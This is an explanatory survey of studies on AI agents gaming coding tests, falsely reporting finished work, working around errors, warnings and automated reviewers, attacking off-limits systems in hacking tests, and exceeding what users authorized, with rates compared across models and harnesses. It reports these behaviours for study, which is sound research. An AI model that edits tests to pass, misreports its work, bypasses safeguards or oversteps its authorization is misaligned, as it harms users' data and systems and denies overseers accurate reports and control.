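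Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing or deleting the tests. This worked best with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly in those ways. Agents could still hard-code answers or redefine equality so that comparisons passed. Read-only access can therefore prevent the most destructive kinds of test gaming even when the model is just as inclined to cheat.

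### Test gaming in 2026

Anthropic continued to test models on impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed the tasks 37.5% of the time with a plain request and 20.0% with an anti-hack prompt, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as its most capable model yet, so here greater capability went with less gaming. The summary also says that Mythos Preview gamed the tasks less than every previous model. But Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 7% with an anti-hack prompt in 2025, so Anthropic must have changed the test since then or left Sonnet 4 out of the comparison. Either way, the figures from the two years can't be treated as a single series.

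Instructing a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce gaming. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, Mythos Preview's gaming rate was 13.3%, and the anti-hack prompt reduced it to 3.8%. Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study, found the same problem in 22 models given 23 cybersecurity challenges. In these challenges, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation's own files. Without a warning, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so the average pass rate of 41.5% fell to 26.1% when only honest passes were counted. Stricter prompts reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it in four models. The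 remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, which is closer to tampering.

Cheating by OpenAI's models increased before it declined. The news outlet Transformer covered the July release under the headline *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, it found less reward hacking by Astra among the lower-severity problems.

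Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements in coding and reasoning. The newest result for Claude comes from an outside researcher, writing as peralice, who tested the model within days on tasks with planted shortcuts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced its rate from 34% to 7%, so the low average may partly reflect an ability to recognize planted shortcuts.

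For comparison, peralice also tested Fable 5.2 on a task with no planted shortcut. The task came from an established benchmark with known scoring flaws, and peralice raised the target so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Peralice calls the findings very tentative but concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates its results and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

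### False reports of finished work

An agent can also deceive the user without changing any tests, by falsely reporting that it ran them or that it finished a job. Such a report can turn a harmless failure into a destructive one. If an agent falsely says it has copied a database and checked the copy, the user may delete the original.

OpenAI tests for this with coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports, and counts how often the model's final message is misleading. This includes false statements about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose that the tool was broken ten times as often as Astra.

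Both tests omit the instructions that OpenAI's products normally include to discourage such deception. OpenAI also warns that the rates on the coding test don't represent ordinary use. The ratios are therefore better evidence of Astra's greater honesty under pressure than of how often either model misleads its users.

Anthropic seems to have made similar progress. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of the system card by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's high rate suggests that this test also used situations that invite dishonesty.

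False reports also make test gaming harder to count. An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the grader at first seemed wrong to peralice because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate. The code used slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the difference mattered. In a METR study described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and inserted code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. Models can also leave a shortcut out of their written reasoning, which makes it even harder to find.

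### Tendency, skill and temptation

Greater capability could affect test gaming in three ways. It could change how inclined a model is to cheat, make its cheating more likely to work, or change how many tasks it can't finish honestly. If agents game a test only when honest work fails, then

share of tasks gamed = share the agent can't pass honestly × chance it tries to cheat × chance the cheating works

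Suppose an older model can't honestly pass 50% of its tasks, tries to cheat on 40% of those, and succeeds half the time. It then cheats successfully on 10% of all its tasks. Its successor can honestly pass all but 20% of the same tasks. It also tries to cheat on 40% of those it can't pass, but succeeds 90% of the time, so it cheats successfully on 7.2% of all its tasks. Once users give the successor harder work, half of which it can't honestly pass, the figure rises to 18%.

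On a benchmark of impossible tasks, the older model would score 20% and the successor 36%, even though both are equally inclined to cheat. ImpossibleBench counts only cheating that succeeds, so differences in skill could explain part of its finding that stronger models cheat more. Skill may also explain why agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier SWE-bench tasks. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated project even to take a shortcut in it. But skill can't explain everything, because the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, which takes very little skill.

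Temptation also matters. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could hand an impossible task to a human, and models cheated somewhat more when they had to keep trying after a failure. Tasks without a maximum score are an exception to the formula, because a model can always try for a higher score, even after honest work has succeeded. This may be another reason o3 cheated much more on RE-Bench than on HCAST, where METR caps the score.

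The inclination to cheat doesn't seem to consistently rise or fall with capability. It rose with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and fell with the more capable Claude 4 models, after Anthropic changed its training. The clearest evidence is GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI released after Astra. It did not clearly improve on GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, and it scored slightly lower on debugging AI research. Yet in an updated version of the coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The models may differ in other abilities, but a general gain in capability is unlikely to explain so large a drop. How a developer rewards and corrects a model during training probably matters more.

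## Persisting past errors and restrictions

Besides failing tests, agents run into missing files, websites that reject their requests, and companies that block commands they consider dangerous. Trouble usually arises when an agent meets an error or a refusal, looks for another way to finish the task, and finds one it isn't authorized to use. The agent then either stops or uses it.

Suppose a user asks for last month's sales figures, but the database rejects the agent's login. The agent could report the problem or look for a copy of the figures in folders it is allowed to use. While looking, it might find a colleague's password in a shared document. The password would probably work, and the user might be pleased, but nobody authorized the agent to log in as someone else.

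Skill matters most when an agent is searching for a way past an error or restriction. A weak agent may never find the password, while a stronger one finds more routes of every kind, including the permitted copy that would make the password unnecessary. Whether the agent takes a route it shouldn't depends on its judgment, meaning how reliably it recognizes and respects limits. If skill grows and judgment stays the same, the agent will probably cross more limits because it finds more ways to cross them, though a more skilled agent can cross fewer if its judgment improves enough.

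Agents can't always tell an error from a restriction. A timeout usually means something is broken, so trying again is sensible. An access-denied message may mean that an administrator wants to keep the agent out, or that someone set the permissions wrongly. An agent that treats every refusal as a fault will get past some misconfigurations, but it will also bypass limits that someone set on purpose.

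### Accidental meltdowns

In *Agent Meltdowns* (May 2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues studied how agents respond to ordinary errors when nobody is attacking them. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behavior in response to a harmless error. They ran agents in isolated software environments that could simulate seven kinds of error. The requests were mundane, such as summarizing a file in two sentences, and each had a control version without an error.

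The researchers tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. The four harnesses were OpenAI's Codex, Claw Code, Magentic-One and the HAL Generalist Agent. Only GPT-5 ran in all four, and it accounted for nearly half of the runs with errors. Codex and Claw Code had full access to files and commands, which Jha and colleagues argue is how many people use them.

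Another language model then searched the record of each run for 13 kinds of unsafe behavior and rated the severity of each instance it found. Experts checked 260 of these instances from GPT-5 runs and agreed with 96.5% of the model's labels and 89.2% of its severity ratings.

Of the 1,920 runs that met an error, 1,244 (just under 65%) included at least one behavior of medium or high severity. Those runs averaged about two such behaviors each, and the agents left about half of the behaviors out of their final reports. In the control runs, agents completed the same tasks almost without harm. The rate varied greatly with the type of error:

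| Error | Runs with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 91.7% |
| Protected file requires administrator rights | 89.4% |
| File is missing | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read the file | 80.0% |
| Web page doesn't exist | 69.5% |
| Web page loads without the requested details | 14.4% |
| Program needs a missing software component | 10.6% |

The agent could still give the user a useful result after the two errors with low rates. In the missing-component case, the user had asked whether a program ran successfully, so "no" was a complete answer. When a page loaded without some details, the agent could summarize the rest. The other errors left it with nothing to report on, which may be why it searched much harder. Rewording the request made much less difference than changing the error.

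The 65% figure includes plans the agent never carried out, failed attempts, misleading claims, and advice to the user to loosen a security setting, so it is not a rate of destructive actions. Deleting data is not one of the 13 categories. With GPT-5, the most common behaviors were contacting an outsider or preparing to (192 instances) and probing websites for missing content (176). GPT-5 changed the access controls on a protected resource, or tried to, only 13 times. The email tool was simulated, so no messages reached anyone. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of overreach than of data loss.

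Some of the overreach was serious, though. In one run, an agent that lacked permission to read a file produced the protected value without opening the file, and exposed unrelated secrets in the process, including the researchers' key to OpenAI's service. In another, GPT-5.2 couldn't find a file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One of these files was an AI safety benchmark that contained requests for help making a bioweapon. The provider's systems flagged and blocked the account behind the agent, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

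Agents took two to three times as many steps when they met an error as they did on the same task without one. Runs with unsafe behavior were longer still, though getting past a restriction itself takes extra steps. Jha and colleagues considered stopping agents after a fixed number of steps. A limit of three steps would have prevented about 70% of the meltdowns but cut off half of the successful runs without errors. A limit of ten would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut off 10.6% of the successful runs without errors.

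### Newer models, more thinking and more persistence

Five of the 13 behaviors became steadily more common both from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and from the smallest GPT-5.4 model to the largest: searching the local system, probing websites, reading files outside the task, evading limits on remote access, and weakening the security of a connection. Jha and colleagues see signs of an "inverse scaling law", under which risk rises with capability. But they warn that the evidence is weaker because their budget limited the number of runs, particularly for models other than GPT-5. Each of those models had 84 runs with errors in each harness, with only nine runs for most types of error.

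Small samples alone probably don't explain the pattern, because random variation is more likely to scramble an order than create one. If the six OpenAI models didn't differ, and there were no ties, a given behavior would follow the order of both release and size only about once in 72 times. Five of the 13 behaviors did, which is far more often. However, the behaviors are not independent, since one long search can produce several of them, and the other eight showed no steady rise.

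The researchers point out that the five behaviors also depend heavily on skill. A weak model that can't find a way around an obstacle will rarely try to get past it, even if its judgment is no better than a stronger model's. The trend could therefore reflect greater skill with no change in judgment, so it doesn't show that newer models had become more reckless. The models' honesty about these actions didn't follow a steady trend. GPT-5 disclosed 74.2% of its unsafe behaviors to the user, GPT-5.2 disclosed 41.6% and GPT-5.4 disclosed 44.0%.

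Jha and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort, and meltdowns occurred at all four. Higher effort generally meant more attempts to evade remote access limits, gain extra privileges or weaken the security of a connection. These comparisons also used the smaller samples, but the model's weights stayed the same throughout. More reasoning seems to have given GPT-5 more ways around an obstacle without making it more cautious about using them.

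A small additional study tested persistence more directly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 four of the error scenarios in Claude Code, with and without a mode that keeps the agent working toward a stated goal. Unsafe behavior appeared in 53 of the 80 runs. With the persistence mode on, unsafe behaviors rose from 39 to 52, and successful ones from 26 to 35. Each condition had only 40 runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

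In one run with this mode, the agent stopped after working out that something was blocking its access to a website. When the mode prompted it to continue, it bypassed the block and saved a note on how to do so again in later sessions. It told the user about the bypass but not about the note. Stopping was the right decision, and the model had the same skills before and after the prompt.

### OpenAI's three restriction tests

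In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of what a model does after it runs into a limit or when an off-limits shortcut is available. All rates below are for maximum reasoning effort, without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

| What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around a warning | 64% | 19% |
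| Disregards an automated reviewer's denial | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |

The warnings test puts the agent in a simulated professional workplace where it has run into a barrier, such as an access-denied message or a content rule. The agent fails if it tries to reach the same result by other means, against the spirit of the restriction. Astra worked around the barrier in almost one run in five. OpenAI notes that most of the situations are low-stakes and that its usual safeguards would plausibly stop many of the workarounds, so the test is a better measure of the agent's tendency to bypass restrictions than of the harm it would cause.

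In the denial test, Auto-review, a second model that is part of Codex, has just blocked one of the agent's commands and told it not to try anything similar. The agent may stop or look for a safer alternative. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were repeats of much the same command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a reviewer that OpenAI had deliberately set up badly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible.

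GPT-5.6 Sol failed much less often here than in the warnings test, probably in part because the denial message is explicit about what the agent must not do, while a warning may leave room for interpretation. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two failure rates doesn't isolate the effect of a clear instruction.

The third test uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden flag from an assigned target. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby system that was off-limits but easier to attack. No warning marks that system, so the agent must infer that attacking it is wrong. OpenAI designed the test after a real break-in by its agents in July. Astra never attacked the planted system, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

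The exact rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. The launch announcement gives 48.2% instead of 55.4%, and a slightly updated version of the test produced 59.6% later in September. OpenAI chose tasks that the models could almost never solve honestly, which made the incentive to attack an off-limits system as strong as possible. The test is therefore a good way to compare two models, but a poor way to predict how often either would attack such a system in ordinary use.

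A model with no failures in *n* independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For example, zero failures in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate of 1%. OpenAI also cautions that the ExploitGym result covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

Undetected attacks are a less likely explanation for the zero. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning. But an attack on another system also leaves evidence in the commands the agent runs. In separate experiments, a monitor that could see both reasoning and commands caught every successful attack on the planted system. Monitoring for attacks can't determine whether Astra held back because it recognized the test.

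Testing at maximum effort may also make the older model look worse than it does at common settings, since OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overreaches partly because it is persistent at the highest effort settings. The GPT-5 results on error recovery are consistent with this for some behaviors. Maximum effort makes Astra's zeros in the other two tests more impressive, because it gave Astra the most opportunity to find and consider a forbidden route.

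### Separating skill from judgment

The updated tests in September also included the smaller models, which helps show the effect of skill. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to exploit the planted system in 19.7% of runs and succeeded in 9.9%. The larger, more skilled GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 59.6% and succeeded in 53.0%. Almost nine in ten of Sol's attempts worked, compared with about half of Luna's.

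This link did not hold in the next generation. GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made no attempts on the planted system. Astra also made none, although it was clearly better at hacking, with working exploits on 42.4% of the full set of ExploitGym challenges compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lack of skill can't explain these results, so most of the change must come from how OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models or how the models recognize such tests.

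The improvement was uneven across restrictions, however. On the warnings test, OpenAI reports only a modest reduction in failures from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, although the same pair went from 59.6% to zero on the planted system. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the new models, improved on its predecessor in the warnings test much more than Sol did. It still tried to get past the automated reviewer in some runs, but it never succeeded. The GPT-6 models may have learned to recognize particular kinds of forbidden action, and may find ordinary office barriers harder to recognize than a break-in. If they had acquired a general respect for limits, their scores on the tests should have moved together more closely.

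The availability of a permitted route also seems to matter a great deal. Every task in OpenAI's simulated workplace applications had a safe solution, and the GPT-5.6 models circumvented restrictions in only 0.4% of cases there and Astra in none. These low rates may partly mean that agents seldom had a reason to circumvent restrictions, whereas every run in the warnings test starts at the barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol still weakened security in 8.1% of cases in the workplace applications, while Astra did so in none.

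### Limits that Astra still crossed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its attacks included attempts to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Every system and reply was simulated, so the attacks harmed nobody.

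These results, which OpenAI published in its system card, complicate the zero on ExploitGym. Both tests involve very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets outside the assignment, but Astra left those targets alone only on ExploitGym. A clearer instruction had a large effect, which suggests that Astra often misjudged what it was allowed to do. That can't be the full explanation, because Astra frequently reasoned about the scope of the task and then went beyond it anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra also considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

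The same sequence appeared when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks with Astra. In one, the user wanted to add fake users to a test workspace. The application blocked this, and Astra created the memberships in the database without asking. In another, the user asked Astra to release emergency changes directly from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the safeguard and tried to release the changes.

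The release case is harder to judge than an attack on an outside system, because the user had asked for something the safeguard prohibited. An agent could reasonably infer that the user wanted an exception. But the user may not have had the authority to grant one, and a rule against releasing unreviewed code is most useful when someone is in a hurry. OpenAI rated the case severity level 3, the highest level it has observed in Astra.

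## How weak and strong models compare in exceeding a request

Most requests come with no warning or blocked command to show the agent where to stop, so it has to infer the limits. Tests so far don't consistently show that stronger models overstep less, even though they should be better at understanding what people mean. This is partly because a model that fails at its work has fewer chances to overstep.

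### How an agent infers the limits

A request usually names an action and an object, as in "clean up this folder". The agent can find more clues in the folder, such as file names, notes and dates, and earlier messages may contain permissions or preferences. If these aren't enough, the agent has to rely on what it learned in training about what users generally want. It then acts on its best guess or asks the user.

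In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are plainly trash and two belong to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", sounds like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live database. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the study deleted the credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files and still passed the task-completion check because the trash was gone.

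Opening the file would have shown the agent that it wasn't trash, but only the user could settle whether to keep old credentials.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a request and looked for the causes. Sometimes the instruction doesn't say clearly where to stop, or a permission from an earlier conversation still seems to apply after the situation has changed. The agent may also find an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user asked about, or a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper route. Each of these gives the agent a plausible reason to do more.

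Some of these oversteps do no damage. In the paper's opening example, a user asks only which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent removes some unimportant ones.

### Stating the limits changes the test

Telling an agent exactly what it may touch is the obvious way to make a test of overreach fair, but it also lets the agent check each action against the written limits instead of inferring them. *Overeager Coding Agents* measures this effect by running 76 scenarios in Claude Code twice, with prompts that were identical except for a block of text stating the permitted scope.

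| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped, scope stated | Overstepped, scope left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The first column alone makes GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, appear never to overstep. That column measures how well models follow written limits, while the other measures how well they infer unwritten ones, which is what most users need. Stating the limits also pushes overstepping toward zero in every model, which makes weak and strong models hard to tell apart. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written approval policy also brought all four models to zero destructive actions.

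The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. When they repeated the test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of runs without a stated scope, compared with 21.1% in the original test. In the full set of 500 scenarios, explicit limits lowered the rate by only about three points for the two models with published figures, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison was also weaker because it was between different scenarios, which varied in many details besides explicitness.

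### The same models in four harnesses

The researchers built the 500 scenarios with a system called OverEager-Gen. They wrote 101 situations by hand, based on known risks and incidents, then used software to vary the wording, the files, the distractions and how clearly the prompt marks the limits. Each scenario contains traps, which are actions the request doesn't cover, and a run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one. Most traps involve changing something, but reading certain sensitive files without permission also counts.

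To check that the traps depended on caution, the researchers compared three scripts for each job, ranging from cautious to overeager. They required the overeager script to trigger traps that the cautious one avoided. No candidate failed this check, and the researchers dropped only five, all because they were duplicates.

They then collected about 7,500 runs from six models in four agent products. Only three of the models ran in all four.

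| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The true rates are probably somewhat lower. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs, 25 of which the automatic check had flagged as overeager. They considered six of those 25 acceptable, all from one type of scenario, and found no overeager runs that the check had missed.

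Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before it continues. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, so asking first doesn't seem to have reduced how much work got done by much. That comparison slightly favors OpenHands because it had twice as long to finish each task and the researchers left out its runs that timed out. But in a repeat of the experiment, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of the cleanup scenarios, compared with 8% for Claude Code.

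Which model oversteps the most also depends on the harness. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped the most in Claude Code but the least in Codex CLI. Capability alone can't explain both results, because the models would rank the same by capability in either harness. Google's two models ran only in Gemini CLI, where Gemini 2.5 Pro overstepped in 16.9% of runs and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.9%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

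How often a model oversteps is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it triggered 14 of the traps that the researchers rated critical, while GLM-4.6 triggered 39. Most of Sonnet's extra oversteps must therefore have been fairly minor.

### One run in five outside the user's authorization

Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina turned their 44 cases into 286 tasks covering software, office work, shopping, travel, health care and other everyday areas. For each task, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post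 a reply containing sensitive code.

Nothing in the simulated environment blocks the unauthorized action, and every task also has a permitted way to finish. The agent can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses any unauthorized proposal but never volunteers a warning. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, totaling 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97 of 100 cases.

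The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The table averages each model's results over the three harnesses.

| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

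Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, for example, completed almost the same share of tasks but differed by eight points in how often they overstepped. This is good evidence that finishing the job doesn't make an agent respect its limits, but weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so the test barely separates them by ability, and a much weaker or stronger model could behave quite differently.

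Reasoning effort made no difference on average, but at high effort GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes were larger than chance would easily explain. The Sol result is only weak evidence against OpenAI's suspicion that the model overreaches partly because it is so persistent at the highest efforts. "High" is two levels below the maximum, and these tasks ended after five minutes or 35 steps, which leaves little room for persistence.

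The harness also made little difference. The average rate was 18.1% in OpenHands, 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 19.6% in Anthropic's. Agents in all three had the same way to contact the user. OpenHands had looked far safer than its competitors in *Overeager Coding Agents*, but that advantage may have come from its settings and the kind of task.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but the study can't establish this because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. In 68% of the runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent asked only after its first unauthorized action. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in nearly half of its runs, more than any other model, but still overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

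Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm, such as losing data or money. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was directly harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a gap small enough to be chance. An agent that understood the stakes and cared about them should have shown a much larger difference. Ordinary pressures, such as a tempting shortcut, led agents to overstep more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), possibly because developers have trained models heavily to resist such attacks.

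### When failure looks like safety

A weak model may have a low rate of harm because it fails early in its tasks, as when an agent can't delete a database because it can't find it. Its successor may look more dangerous just because it completes more of each task. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to separate, at least roughly, how much of a task a model can complete from how likely it is to do harm along the way.

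One study tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects. Some of the projects contain malicious instructions, and others contain warnings that the agent should heed. The remaining 186 tasks are the closest to ordinary overreach, because the request is reasonable, nobody is attacking, and the agent can choose between safe and risky ways of doing the job. In one, a user wants to deal with one project's outdated files, and the agent can use either a tool that moves only those files into quarantine or a faster tool that deletes a cache that other projects share.

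A run counts as harmful if the agent breaks a safety rule at any point, even if it then stops or fails to finish. By this measure, 54.7% of usable runs were harmful even for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Hu and colleagues built the tasks around tempting risks, so these figures are useful for comparing models but a poor guide to everyday use.

DeepSeek-V3.2 looks like a case of a better model doing more harm. Its harmful rate was 79.6%, up from 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. Over the same step, the incapability rate fell from 26.1% to 13.8%. This rate covers runs in which the agent did no harm but also made no useful progress, as well as runs in which it refused to act although a safe option existed. Hu and colleagues remove these runs before they calculate the harmful rate, so that a model gets no credit for doing nothing. To put them back in, one can use

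harmful share of all runs = harmful rate × (1 − incapability rate)

Multiplying the harmful rate among runs that did not fail by the share of runs that did not fail gives the share of all runs that were harmful. This is 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3 (0.724 × 0.739) and 68.6% for V3.2 (0.796 × 0.862). Harm therefore rose by 15 points across all runs but by only seven points across runs that did not fail. If V3.2 had failed less often but kept V3's harmful rate, 62.4% of its runs would have been harmful. By this estimate, about nine of the 15 points come from V3.2 failing less often, and about six from it causing harm more often when it did not fail.

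This doesn't fully excuse V3.2's results, because the share of all runs that ended in a safe completion or a justified refusal fell from 20.4% to 17.6%. On balance, the newer model's greater competence led to more harm and no additional safe work.

The same arithmetic changes how other models compare. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures with the formula above.

| Model | Harmful rate, no attacker or warning | Harmful rate, all tasks | Incapability rate | Harmful share of all runs |
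|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9% | 72.4% | 26.1% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.8% | 79.6% | 13.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0% | 78.6% | 9.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.3% | 77.3% | 9.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 73.4% | 7.0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.1% | 77.0% | 7.3% | 71.4% |
| GLM-5 | 66.3% | 71.0% | 11.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.6% | 63.9% | 17.6% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 54.7% | 14.5% | 46.8% |

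Over all runs, DeepSeek-V3 looks almost as safe as GPT-5.4. Without the runs in which they achieved nothing, it did harm noticeably more often.

The effect is clearer when the same models are run in different harnesses. Hu and colleagues ran all 13 models on 100 of the tasks in their own simple harness and in two others. The average incapability rate rose from 11.3% in their own harness to 22.1% and 20.9% in the others, while the share of runs that ended safely stayed at about 26%. The harmful share of all runs therefore fell from 62.5% to about 53%. This drop came mainly from agents failing more often, so a tester who counted only harmful runs would have wrongly concluded that the other two harnesses made the agents safer.

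Gemini 3.8 Flash is a smaller example, from the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Among the tasks it completed in OpenHands, it overstepped about as often at low effort as at high effort (19% and 20%). Its overall rate of overstepping fell from 19.9% at low effort to 16.8% at high effort, but it also completed fewer of its tasks (61%, down from 92%), often because it kept exploring until it ran out of steps. It overstepped on some of the tasks it failed, too. In one run, it was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched the user's home folder, read a private finance file and never finished.

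*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that some agents given disguised harmful requests seemed safer on more complex tasks because they couldn't complete them.

### Why removing the failures is not enough

Leaving out harmless failures corrects one distortion but creates another, because the harmful rate can fall from one model to the next even when both do harm equally often. Runs that fail after doing damage still count as harmful. Suppose a weak model does harm in 40 runs out of 100, fails harmlessly in 40 and works safely in 20. Its harmful rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If a stronger model does harm in the same 40 runs but works safely in the other 60, its harmful rate is 40%.

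The two rates also come from different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 made progress on some tasks where V3 made none, and if those tasks offer more ways to do damage, its harmful rate could rise even if it was just as careful as V3. Comparing two models only on tasks where both make progress would be fairer. Even then, the stronger model might do more harm because it can find risky options that the weaker one misses.

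These problems matter less for the Qwen3.5 models, whose incapability rates are close together. The largest of the three did harm less often than the smallest, by 11 points on the tasks with no attacker or warning and by five points overall. The harm rate also fell from GLM-4.7 to the newer GLM-5. It rose by 11 points from DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 on the tasks with no attacker or warning. Each model had only about 160 usable runs on those tasks, so chance could easily explain a gap smaller than about 10 points. These mixed results are too few to establish a general trend in either direction.

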